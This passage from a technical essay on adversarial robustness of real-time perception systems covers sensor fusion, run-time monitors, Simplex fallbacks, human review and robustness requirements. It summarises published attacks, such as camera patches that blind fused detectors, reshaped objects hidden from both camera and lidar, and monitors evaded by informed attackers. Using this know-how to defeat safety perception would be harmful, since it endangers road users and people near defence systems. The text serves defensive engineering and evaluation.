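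The guarantee also applies only to the stated kind of change. A 32-by-32-pixel sticker that changes each pixel by half the brightness range moves a greyscale image an L2 distance of 16, over a hundred times the radius of 36/255. The patch defences described earlier have proofs for that kind of attack but not for small changes across the whole image. Verifiers can also handle some physical changes. PyRAT solved all 100 problems in a VNN-COMP set on camera movement, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

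A certificate for the classifier may not hold for the whole system. It covers only changes within a certified radius of the crop the classifier received. If an attacker makes the detector shift its box by a few pixels, the new crop can differ from the old one by much more than that radius. A certificate for one sensor's classifier also does not automatically cover a decision that combines several sensors.

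Finally, a proof describes a mathematical network that the chip only approximates. If engineers prove a claim about a 32-bit network and then convert it to 8-bit numbers, they need to repeat the proof for the 8-bit version. Small errors in the Lipschitz constant also matter because they compound across layers. If each of 100 layers has a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the true bound for the whole network is about 1.105, and the stated radius is about 10% too large. Hu and colleagues use approximate calculations to keep their matrices nearly orthogonal during training and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Before deployment, engineers should compute a safe upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ from the finished weights and use it in the certificate.

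In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another because the two machines rounded their calculations differently. An image very close to a class boundary could therefore get one class on the computer that ran the proof and another on the embedded chip. PyRAT's developers say their bounds allow for rounding errors, which removes part of the risk. The proof would still need to match the number format and order of operations on the deployed chip, or include enough margin to cover the differences.

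## Does a second sensor make the classification robust?

A second sensor makes a classifier more robust if an attack misleads only one sensor and the system can still use the other's data. In tests on driving systems, these conditions were often not met. Patterns added to the camera image made six camera–lidar detectors lose most of their confidence that a car was ahead, although the lidar data had not changed. In another study, researchers produced objects that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. A second sensor can also make deadlines harder to meet, because its data need processing and may arrive late.

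### Where the system combines the data

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by whether they combine data, features or decisions. Data-level fusion combines measurements before the main network processes them. For example, a system might give each lidar point the colour of the matching image pixel, or add radar data to the image as an extra channel. In feature-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its measurements into a list of numbers called features. Shared layers then merge the lists and produce one answer. In decision-level fusion, each sensor's network outputs its own bounding boxes and classes, and a rule or another network combines them.

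Data-level fusion can use a single large network, but it can't start until both measurements have arrived and been aligned. With feature-level fusion, the two sensors' networks can run at the same time on separate chips, though the shared layers must wait for the slower one. A decision-level system can report the camera's classification on time and add the lidar's later, but it has to run two complete networks. In the earlier 33 ms budget, detection and classification take 13 ms. Running a second pair of networks of the same size on the same chip would add another 13 ms, which exceeds the 8.3 ms of slack and would make the frame 4.7 ms late.

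The same choice affects how much an attack on one sensor can change the combined result. Suppose a fused classifier adds a camera score of 2.5 to a radar score of 1.5, where a positive total means "truck". The attack on the linear classifier described earlier could lower the camera score by 5.1. The total would then fall from 4.0 to −1.1 and the answer would change to "bulldozer", even though the radar score would still be positive. A decision-level rule can give each sensor one vote, so that a wrong camera classification counts the same however confident the camera is.

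According to Cheng and colleagues, most recent research models use feature-level fusion because it performs better, while the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI use decision-level fusion. Results for one design may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

### What a vote gains from independent errors

Suppose three classifiers, each with its own sensor, choose between two classes and each err on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, a two-of-three vote is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

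$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

The vote errs 2.8% of the time. Now suppose an attack defeats all three classifiers on 5% of inputs and has no effect on the rest. The error rate becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.028 \approx 0.077.$$

The vote would still err less often than any one classifier, 7.7% of the time compared with 14.5%. But about two thirds of its errors would come from the shared failure, and more accurate sensors could not bring its error rate below 5%.

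If an attack always fools one of the three sensors, the vote is right only when both of the others are right, which happens 81% of the time. The resulting 19% error rate is almost twice that of one unaffected sensor used alone. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that sensor fusion can amplify the effects of an attack, and this is a simple way for that to happen.

When two sensors disagree there is no majority, so the designer has to choose a rule. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of drones and reports a drone in 10% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If the system raises an alarm when either sensor reports a drone, it misses only 1% of drones but raises a false alarm in 19% of empty scenes. If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses 19% of drones and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. The rule also determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool. Under the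 "either" rule, the attacker must fool both sensors to hide a drone but only one to cause a false alarm. Under the "both" rule, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a drone, while causing a false alarm requires fooling both.

### Attacks through the camera alone

Cheng and colleagues tested six detectors that combine camera and lidar at the data or feature level. They assumed an attacker who knew each detector completely but could alter only the camera's input. In one test, they edited a one-metre-square pattern onto the back of a car in recorded video, and in the other, they edited a larger pattern onto the road in front of a stationary vehicle. The table gives each detector's average confidence in detecting the patterned car and, for the road pattern, its mAP over seven types of object.

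| Detector | Confidence in car, no pattern | Confidence in car, pattern on car | mAP, no pattern (%) | mAP, pattern on road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 82.4 | 35.3 |
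| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

In all six detectors that combine camera and lidar data, average confidence in the car fell below 0.3, the threshold for reporting an object. It dropped by 79% on average, compared with 90% in the camera-only detector, so the lidar helped only a little. The result is more troubling because lidar is usually more useful than a camera for locating objects in three dimensions, yet interfering with the camera was enough to spoil the combined result.

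The road pattern harmed only the two BEVFusion detectors. Both process images with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image, while most of the others use a convolutional network, which concentrates on small neighbourhoods. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the image areas it was most sensitive to moved towards the objects. The choice of camera network may therefore matter as much as the fusion method, although the evidence is a heatmap rather than a repeat of the attack.

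Each of the two tests used a single driving clip. The researchers designed the pattern on the first half and tested it on the second, so the results may not carry over to other places. They also printed a road pattern, photographed three people near it, and inserted the photographs into recorded frames whose lidar data came from another scene with a similar layout. Average confidence in detecting the people fell from 0.67 to 0.22, but no vehicle recorded the attack with both sensors at once.

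Even crude interference with a camera can degrade a fused model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five models, without using knowledge of the models' parameters. Strong blur on the front camera lowered the mean average precision of both object detectors by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. In one of the models that estimate distance, blur multiplied the average error by five, while the most damaging radar disturbance raised it by about 13%.

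These figures do not establish that radar is harder to attack, because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to losing 70% of the radar points. The damage from blur also levelled off at nearly the same value for every type of strong blur, possibly because only the front camera's images were altered. The detectors may have missed almost everything in that view while still finding objects in the others.

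Another explanation for the small effect of losing radar data is that the models rely mainly on the camera and treat radar as supplementary, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A model that barely uses its radar will pass any test that disturbs the radar, but the radar will also help little when the camera fails. Object detectors of this kind commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. If a pattern hides a car from the camera, such a system may discard the radar echo that would have revealed the car.

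### One object that misleads two sensors

A printed pattern leaves an object's shape unchanged, so lidar can still measure it. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors at once by changing the object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar points. They assumed full knowledge of the driving software and used optimisation to make small changes to the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. They counted a success only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, because no rule for combining the two networks' outputs can then recover it.

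The altered objects escaped detection in 91 to 100% of 100 recorded driving scenes, depending on the object and the software. Each combination of camera and lidar networks had detected the unaltered versions in every scene. Randomly changing the cone's shape by a similar amount prevented detection in only 8% of scenes, so an unusual shape alone does not explain the effect. Objects designed for one combination of networks also escaped detection by others about 75% of the time.

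The physical evidence is again more limited. The researchers printed the cone at about one seventh of full size and placed it at 20 positions on a model road. The camera and lidar both missed it at 18 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19. On a real road, they tested only the lidar, using an altered cube 75 centimetres wide. The lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99.

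Cao and colleagues also tried several defences. The best of four ways of simplifying the camera and lidar data reduced the attack's success rate to 66%, and retraining the camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69%. The attacker had not adapted to either defence, so both would probably protect less against one who had. They did not test learned fusion or a system that also uses radar. The study used small obstacles that a car should avoid, and does not show that a truck could be hidden this way.

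Visible and infrared cameras can also share a weakness. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch whose colours affect its appearance in both kinds of image. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tests attacks on detectors with early, middle and late fusion, and on separate visible and thermal detectors. Changing the type of fusion may therefore not be enough of a defence.

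*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the fusion network's assumption that visible and infrared evidence for an object will appear in the same place. The attack shifts the infrared evidence away from the visible object. Comparing the two positions before fusion might reveal the shift, but the merged features may no longer contain enough information to detect it.

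None of these studies tested radar images combined with optical ones. A radar and a camera are more likely to fail independently than two cameras, because paint that confuses a camera has little effect on a radar echo. But if the sensors are on different satellites or aircraft, they may pass over the same place minutes apart. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so the system could mistake its movement for a conflict between sensors, or combine images of two different trucks.

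### Checking whether the sensors agree

A consistency check compares the sensors' reports before the system trusts the combined answer. It can compare the class, position, size or speed of an object. Suppose the camera estimates distance with a typical error of 2 metres and the radar with a typical error of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two estimates is

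$$\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.06 \text{ metres}.$$

A check might raise an alarm when the estimates differ by more than three times this amount, or 6.2 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, each object would then trigger a false alarm in 0.27% of comparisons, or one every 37 seconds at ten comparisons a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but slow the response to a real attack.

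Checking whether the two sensors agree takes almost no computing time, and it suits attacks that affect only one sensor. But a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and the check does nothing if both sensors miss the same object, as they did in the experiments with altered shapes. Zhou and colleagues recommend consistency checks and a way to continue with one sensor when the other fails, but they did not build or test either.

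Another approach gives less weight to a sensor that seems unreliable. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that fusing a damaged camera signal with lidar can give worse results than using lidar alone. When a sensor failed, a standard method lost about 5 percentage points on a measure of how well it divided the scene into labelled objects, while a method that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2. The second method was also six times as fast, so estimating reliability need not slow a system down.

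*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) explains why an ordinary fusion network can handle a noisy sensor badly. Many networks combine features using weights that must add up to one, and they may give a large weight to large values produced by noise. In a test that added noise to recorded speech, such a network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 45.3%. A network that estimated the uncertainty of each input still reached 71.2%, the same accuracy it had with no sound, which suggests it had learned to ignore the sound once noise made it useless.

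Both tests involved faults or noise rather than a deliberate attack, which can do more harm. Noise usually makes a network less confident, but an optimised attack can make it very confident in the wrong class. A system that weights sensors by confidence might then give the attacked camera more weight than the unaffected radar. The reliability estimate needs its own adaptive test, in which the attacker tries to change the classification while keeping the attacked sensor's estimated reliability high.

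Training can prepare a model for missing data. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) describes a fusion layer trained with some of its inputs randomly hidden, so that it can work with whichever ones are available. Inputs are hidden only during training, so this adds nothing to the running time. This training would also suit a system with a deadline, which could answer without waiting for a late sensor. The model still needs some indication that a sensor is unreliable, because false data do not look like missing data.

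### What can be proved about a fused decision

A fused classifier can have a larger certified radius than either sensor's classifier alone. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.5 in favour of truck and a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave a radius of about 0.35. Suppose a second sensor's classifier has the same margin and constant, there are only two classes, and the system averages the two lists of scores. The average still has a margin of 0.5, but a change to the camera image moves the average only half as far as it moves the camera classifier's scores, so the certified radius for an attack on the camera alone doubles to about 0.71. If the attacker changes both inputs, the certified radius for the combined change is 0.5.

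The gain depends on the second sensor being right. If it favours bulldozer by 0.4, the averaged margin shrinks to 0.05, and the radius for an attack on the camera falls to 0.07, a fifth of the camera's radius when used alone. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a more general lower bound for late fusion and also concludes that larger margins for the individual sensors make the combined system more robust.

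*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies robustness to a different kind of attack, in which an attacker may change a limited number of elements of each input by any amount. An element can be a pixel, a video frame or a sound sample. The method repeatedly selects a few elements at random from each input, classifies each selection and takes a vote. A selection with no altered elements gives the same answer as before the attack, so the attacker can influence only the votes from the other selections.

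Let $p_A$ be the share of all possible selections that vote for the winning class, $p_B$ the share for the next class, and $q$ the probability that a selection contains no altered elements. The attacker can switch at most a share $1-q$ of the votes, and each switched vote lowers one share and raises the other. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the winner cannot change if

$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q).$$

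Wang and colleagues tested emotion recognition from 108 video frames and 79,380 sound samples, using 5 frames and 1,000 samples in each selection. If an attacker alters 8 elements of each input, the chance $q$ that a selection contains no altered elements is about 0.61, so the lead has to be at least 0.78. They certified more than 40% of test inputs as correct against this attack, while an earlier method designed for a single input certified none.

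With 10 altered elements in each input, their certified accuracy dropped suddenly to zero. At that point, $q$ is about 0.54 and the formula requires a lead of 0.93. The researchers used 100 selections per input, and even if all of them agree, statistical uncertainty limits the proven value of $p_A$ to about 0.91, which is too low to meet that requirement. More selections could restore some certificates, but even 100 would take the earlier 4 ms classifier 400 ms.

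A second test, closer to target classification, identified the road surface from a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. Its certificates cover only very small attacks. Each selection kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. If an attacker alters more than about 30 pixels in each image, such as a square six pixels wide, the required lead exceeds 1, so no number of selections could produce a certificate. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that combine text with images or sound, also describes proofs for the complete fused system as a remaining challenge.

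### Waiting for the slowest sensor

A lidar that sweeps ten times a second delivers data every 100 ms, a third as often as the camera in the earlier budget. If a system waits for a new measurement from both sensors before each classification, it can produce only ten classifications a second. If an object comes into view just after a sweep, almost 100 ms may pass before the lidar measures it and computing can start.

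Waiting for every sensor also makes missed deadlines more common. If each sensor's data are late in 1% of cases, and the delays are independent, at least one of two sensors is late in about 2% of cases and at least one of three in about 3%. An attacker who slows the camera's network can delay the fused answer even if the lidar's network has finished. According to Gu and colleagues, the computation needed for fusion can depend on the number of objects or other items being combined, so this step can become slow too.

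A system that does not wait can use the most recent lidar sweep with every camera frame, but that sweep may be up to 100 ms old. A car crossing the view at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. At 40 metres, with the focal length of 2,000 pixels used earlier, that is 69 pixels in the image. The lidar points could then fall beside the car or on another object, and a consistency check might wrongly flag the effect of the delay as an attack.

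Engineers can reduce the error by estimating the car's speed and moving the old points to where they should be now. This works well for steady movement but less well when the car brakes or turns, and the speed estimate may itself come from the sensor under attack. At a minimum, each measurement needs a time stamp from a shared clock, and the system needs a maximum age for the data it uses.

### Combining several frames

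A system with only one sensor can still collect evidence over time. If it votes over five frames at 30 frames a second, the fifth arrives 133 ms after the first, which is close to the 150 ms delay at which the driving networks described at the start began to fail. A vote over the latest five frames can give a new answer every 33 ms, but a majority can't recognise a new object until its third frame, 67 ms after its first.

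If the classifier errs on 10% of frames and the errors are independent, a five-frame vote errs only 0.9% of the time. Neighbouring frames are rarely independent, especially when a pattern is fixed to the object. Suppose that in 80% of cases all five frames share the same result, right or wrong, and in the other 20% they are independent. The error rate of the vote is then

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.009 \approx 0.082.$$

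The vote reduces the error only from 10% to 8.2% and delays the classification by up to 133 ms. More frames would barely help, because the shared errors alone contribute 8 percentage points.

A majority vote across frames can help an attacker. If a pattern fools the classifier in 60% of frames and the errors are independent, it fools a five-frame vote 68% of the time. Voting helps only if the classifier is right in more than half of the frames.

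Cao and colleagues showed in simulation how strong the correlation can be. A car controlled by Apollo approached the altered cone 100 times and hit it every time, though it always stopped for a normal cone. Its camera and lidar networks both missed the altered cone in every frame, so voting over frames could not have prevented the collisions.

Frames taken from different angles might be more useful, but only if the angles differ enough. A car crossing the view 40 metres away at 50 km/h turns less than 3 degrees relative to the camera in 133 ms. Cheng and colleagues rotated a road pattern by up to 15 degrees in either direction, and it still reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by at least 48% at every angle they tried.

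Distance had a sharper effect. The same pattern reduced mAP by 59% at 9 metres but by less than 1% at 10 metres. An approaching vehicle may therefore detect the objects around the pattern correctly at first and then lose them. A tracker that retains earlier detections could keep tracking those objects for a while, whereas a vote over only the latest five frames would soon drop them.

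## What should happen when the classifier cannot be trusted in time?

When a classifier's answer is doubtful and the deadline is close, the system needs a fallback that is prepared in advance and practical to use often, because current monitors raise many false alarms. The monitors tested against informed attackers also still miss many attacks. Doing nothing is an acceptable fallback for some uses, but not for a car approaching an obstacle or a defence against an incoming object. In both of those cases, a person may have too little time to check the classifier's answer.

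### What a monitor measures

A run-time monitor scores each of the classifier's answers for signs that it may be wrong. If the score crosses a threshold, the system abstains, giving no class and handing the case to a fallback. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, the smudge over the airfield that scored 0.8 for drone and 0.2 for bird would go to the fallback. Other monitors measure how unfamiliar the input is, for example by how far the network's internal features lie from their average for the predicted class in the training data, or check for unusual activity in particular neurons. No monitor helps if the detector missed the object, because there is then no answer to score.

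An attacker who knows how the score is computed can search for an image that gets the wrong class and a normal score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tried to make this harder by training a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool both networks. The monitor raises an alarm when the verifier gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose. This takes one extra forward pass, which they timed at about 0.36 ms for small images and 1.4 ms for larger ones. These times may be batch averages, but even a second 4 ms pass would fit in the earlier budget's 8.3 ms of slack.

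The table shows how many successful attacks the monitor caught when the attacker knew both networks. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels wide, three times as wide as those in CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Limit on the attack | Caught at 1% false alarms (%) | Caught at 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 21.5 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| STL-10 | 8/255 per value | 29.0 | 46.9 |
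| STL-10 | L2 distance of 3 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

The L2 attack nearly always succeeded on the small images but did worse than the other attack on the large ones. Its distance limit of 3 probably explains much of this difference. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of only 1.7, so a limit of 3 allows much larger changes than those used to train the verifier. The same change moves a 96 by 96 colour image a distance of 5.2, so for these images a limit of 3 is tighter than a limit of 8/255 per value.

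These rates are low, but older monitors based on confidence or internal features did substantially worse under the per-value attacks. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for robots that predict future video frames before they act. At 5% false alarms, a monitor caught 62% of attacks at the smallest budget and all of them at two larger ones. When the attacker also tried to keep the monitor's score normal, the damage to the prediction fell from 0.279 to 0.064. I don't expect this to carry over to classifiers, because an attacker only has to push an image across the nearest boundary to change its class, while this attack had to distort a whole predicted scene.

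A certificate can also be used to detect attacks. An attack smaller than the certified radius of the received image cannot have changed the predicted class. A system that rejects every image whose radius is below the budget $\varepsilon$ therefore catches every successful attack within that budget, but it also rejects any ordinary image near a class boundary.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to ordinary networks by estimating each network's sensitivity near the image. On CIFAR-10, the monitors rejected every attack tested within the budget, with a formal guarantee for 62 to 82% of them. But at an L2 budget of 0.5, one monitor also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%. On ImageNet, the false alarm rate was 3.6%, but the budget was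 only 0.1. Spread evenly over a photograph, that changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

Some monitors are too slow for real-time use. The one in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) takes 0.12 seconds per image, or nearly four camera frames. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that searches for similar earlier inputs and compares their decisions with the new one. The paper leaves for future work how to store new inputs that arrive during a search.

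### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and that one input in 1,000 is attacked. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087.$$

Out of 100,000 inputs, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 attacked ones and 999 of the 99,900 normal ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames and about 18 false alarms a minute. If the monitor had the verifier's 21.5% detection rate instead of 95%, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

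Attacks are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. A system might run for a year without one and then face an attack in every frame for a minute. During that year every alarm is false, so the people who receive them have good reason to stop paying attention.

Requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every nine hours if they were independent, but an odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. The rule also misses more attacks. If a monitor catches 21.5% of attacked frames independently, it will flag any given three in a row only 1% of the time.

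An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful, because it raises the probability of an attack 87-fold. If a response prevents harm $H$ when the alarm is right and costs $C$ when it is wrong, it is worthwhile on average when

$$0.087\,H > 0.913\,C,$$

or when $H$ is more than about 10.5 times $C$. Easing off the accelerator might pass this test where an emergency stop on a busy road would not. A system can therefore respond mildly to a first alarm and more strongly if the doubt persists.

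### Handing over to a simpler component

The Simplex design lets engineers use a complex component without trusting it. It combines a high-performance controller (which may contain neural networks), a simple backup that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not do the same job as the high-performance controller, as long as it keeps the system safe.

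The monitor in this design usually measures the system's physical state, such as its speed and distance from obstacles, rather than the network's confidence, so it can intervene whether the cause was an attack, a fault or an unusual scene. Late outputs are even easier to detect, since the monitor needs only a clock.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design on real hardware, with the neural network and the safety software isolated from each other on one chip. In a test that balanced a pendulum, the monitor computed its measure of instability in less than half a microsecond. The whole loop, including the network, took up to 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available. The 0.024 ms margin is uncomfortably thin, because 3.976 ms is the slowest of 10,000 runs and not a proven bound.

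Their second test used a small rover with a lidar that delivered data every 100 ms. As an obstacle got closer, the backup limited the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stopped the rover until an operator acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one 100 ms period. The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front ones because the corridor was only two metres wide and cautious settings would have caused many false stops. They also warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a system unstable.

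Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, applied the design to perception. Their backup groups lidar points by simple geometry and checks whether an obstacle exists, without trying to say what it is. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Low obstacles must be closer before the guarantee applies, and this limits how fast the car may drive.

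In simulation, the researchers made the driving network ignore an obstacle in the car's lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the backup and in none with it. But when the obstacle was beside the lane, the car with the backup completed only 10% of its routes, because the backup kept stopping it unnecessarily. This rose to 70% when the backup received the network's estimate of where the lanes were.

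That improvement may be risky under attack. The proof assumes that lane detection is correct when obstacle detection fails. In this system both come from one network that reads the same camera, so a single pattern might cause both to fail. The researchers inserted the errors directly instead of attacking the camera, so they did not test this. They also assumed that obstacles do not move and that the sensors work properly.

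### When doing nothing causes harm

The right fallback depends on what happens if the system does not act. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second identity check for face recognition and a safe stop for driving. At an airfield, holding a departure while a second sensor checks a smudge the classifier cannot identify delays the flight by a few minutes. A system that sorts satellite images of ships can leave a doubtful image unlabelled until the satellite's next pass.

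Collision avoidance is harder because braking and not braking can both hurt someone. But a car should avoid hitting a solid object whatever its class, so a simple component that detects only the presence of an obstacle can take over. However, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such safeguards protect the vehicle and do not account for whether it can still complete its task.

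Defence against an incoming object lacks this advantage, because doing nothing may let a missile kill people and firing on an airliner will kill those aboard. A simple radar calculation can show that the object is approaching and when it will arrive, but the decision depends on what it is. No simple verified component can establish that when the classifier can't. Measures that do little harm in either case, such as warning people to take shelter or pointing another sensor at the object, make better automatic fallbacks than firing or ignoring it.

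The fallback's detection range also limits how long the system can wait before braking. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If the backup is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at 30 metres, the remaining 14 metres give the system one second for everything it must do before braking. The classifier can collect up to 30 more frames in that second, so one doubtful frame is no reason to brake immediately. The lidar in Bansal and colleagues' simulation delivered data only twice a second, so waiting for one new sweep could use up half of that time.

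### Can a person check the answer in time?

Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if that person has time to review them. Suppose each image takes two seconds to review, which is optimistic for all but easy cases. Eighteen false alarms a minute would then take 36 seconds to review. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 90 a minute, or three minutes of work for each minute of video. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds, so human review of single frames is too slow for emergency braking. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues observe that in autonomous systems perception usually feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight.

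Even with more time, the person may still rely on the classifier. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse on the monitoring task. They missed events the aid had not reported, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A laboratory task is a limited guide to how trained crews behave, but the pattern is worrying for a reviewer who sees only the classifier's label and the image it misclassified.

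In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, although nobody had attacked its software. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, which is far longer than a camera frame but was not enough time to correct the label.

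Human review is nominal if the reviewer has no independent evidence, has no time to use it, or knows that the system will go ahead anyway when time runs out. Engineers can test for this by inserting known errors during exercises and measuring how many the reviewers correct before the deadline. Any legal duty to exercise human judgement would be hard to meet with a reviewer who approves nearly all of these errors.

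### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker may not need to cause a wrong answer if a refusal does the same damage. The easiest way to cause a refusal may be to show the system something unlike its training data, which requires no knowledge of the network. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a subtler attack on text classifiers. It alters the text to set off the monitor and make people distrust it, while the classifier still gives the right answer.

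Common tests can hide how easily small changes make a classifier refuse, because many of them count every refusal of an altered image as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, examined a method for handwritten digits that refused only 1.82% of unaltered images and scored 75.5% on such a test. But a change of at most five brightness levels could make it refuse 99.3% of the digits. They propose counting a refusal as an error when the change is small, and accepting it when the change is large enough that a correct answer may be impossible. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier that can abstain must trade normal performance against robustness, whatever rule decides when it abstains.

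Refusals also use up the capacity of the person or system that handles them. The reviewer who needs two seconds per image can handle 30 a minute, so 18 false alarms a minute leave room for only 12 more. An attacker can use up that room by triggering 12 alarms a minute, in fewer than 1% of the frames.

Gu and colleagues measured the same effect in the system that sends uncertain images from a device to a shared server. The server could process about 36 images a second. With 50 requests a second in total, it reached that limit once half came from the attacker. Near the limit, the 99th-percentile delay for other users rose by a factor of 2 to 13, depending on how the requests were timed. The server's larger network was also an imperfect fallback, since its accuracy fell from 90.6% on the original images to 82.4% on the attacked ones.

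Their defence limits how many images each user can send to the server, reserves part of the queue for logged-in users, and serves those users first, without trying to recognise attacks. In a simulated attack from many false identities, only 0.1% of logged-in users' requests to the server took longer than 100 ms, compared with 90.5% of requests from legitimate users who had not logged in. An overall limit on users who had not logged in nearly eliminated the delays, partly because more people received the device's own, less accurate answer. This lowered the estimated accuracy for legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

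A camera on a mast has no user accounts to limit, so the nearest equivalent is to limit how much of the fallback's time any one object or part of the image can take. A strange pattern in one corner then cannot stop a reviewer from seeing a drone in another. Engineers would have to choose the limit carefully, because once an object reaches it, the system must either ignore the object or act on an untrusted classification.

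## What robustness should a system have to show before it is used?

Before a system is used, tests should show that it classifies enough attacked inputs correctly before the deadline, and that it hands over safely when it cannot. None of the main laws, directives and standards on AI sets a numerical minimum for adversarial attacks, so the organisation that buys or operates the system has to set one itself. That minimum means little unless the requirement also specifies the attack, the conditions and the amount of testing.

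### The parts of a requirement

A requirement should first specify the operating conditions: the sensor, the light and weather, the objects and their distances, how many objects may be in view, and the computer that runs the network. If it omits one, a supplier can test in easy conditions. Shaya's radar classifiers, for example, did badly in cluttered scenes even without an attack. A computer that is fast enough on a laboratory bench may slow down in a sealed box on a mast in summer heat.

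The threat model should list the attackers it excludes as well as those it covers. If it excludes an attacker who taps the camera's cable, some other requirement has to protect the cable. Assuming that the attacker fully knows the network is usually safest, since attackers who knew nothing about it did only ten points worse in RAND's test. The budget, meaning how much the attacker can change, has to fit the attacker. For paint, it might be a share of the object's surface, and for a latency attack, the size and number of patterns in view. A small per-pixel limit can stay as a minimum test that takes little effort, despite doubts about whether it describes a real attacker.

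A system needs to meet a minimum robust accuracy for each class, because an average can hide poor accuracy on one class. If a test set holds 900 birds and 100 drones, a classifier that gets every bird right and misses half the drones scores 95%.

Limits on latency, abstention and errors only work if they are applied together, because a system can keep latency low by abstaining on difficult inputs and keep abstentions low by guessing. The same requirement should cover the fallback used when the system abstains, and testers should evaluate that fallback at the abstention rate an attacker could cause.

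### Counting only correct answers that arrive in time

Suppose a laboratory runs two tests on the same 100 images. One attack makes 20 answers wrong without delaying any, and a latency attack makes 15 answers late without changing any class. The laboratory reports 80% robust accuracy and 85% of answers on time. Readers can't tell from these percentages how many images an attacker could defeat by choosing between the two attacks for each image. If the 15 late images are all among the 20 wrong ones, the attacker defeats 20. If none of them are, the attacker defeats 35, and the system works on only 65%.

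The requirement should therefore set a minimum for the share of attacked inputs that the system answers correctly before the deadline:

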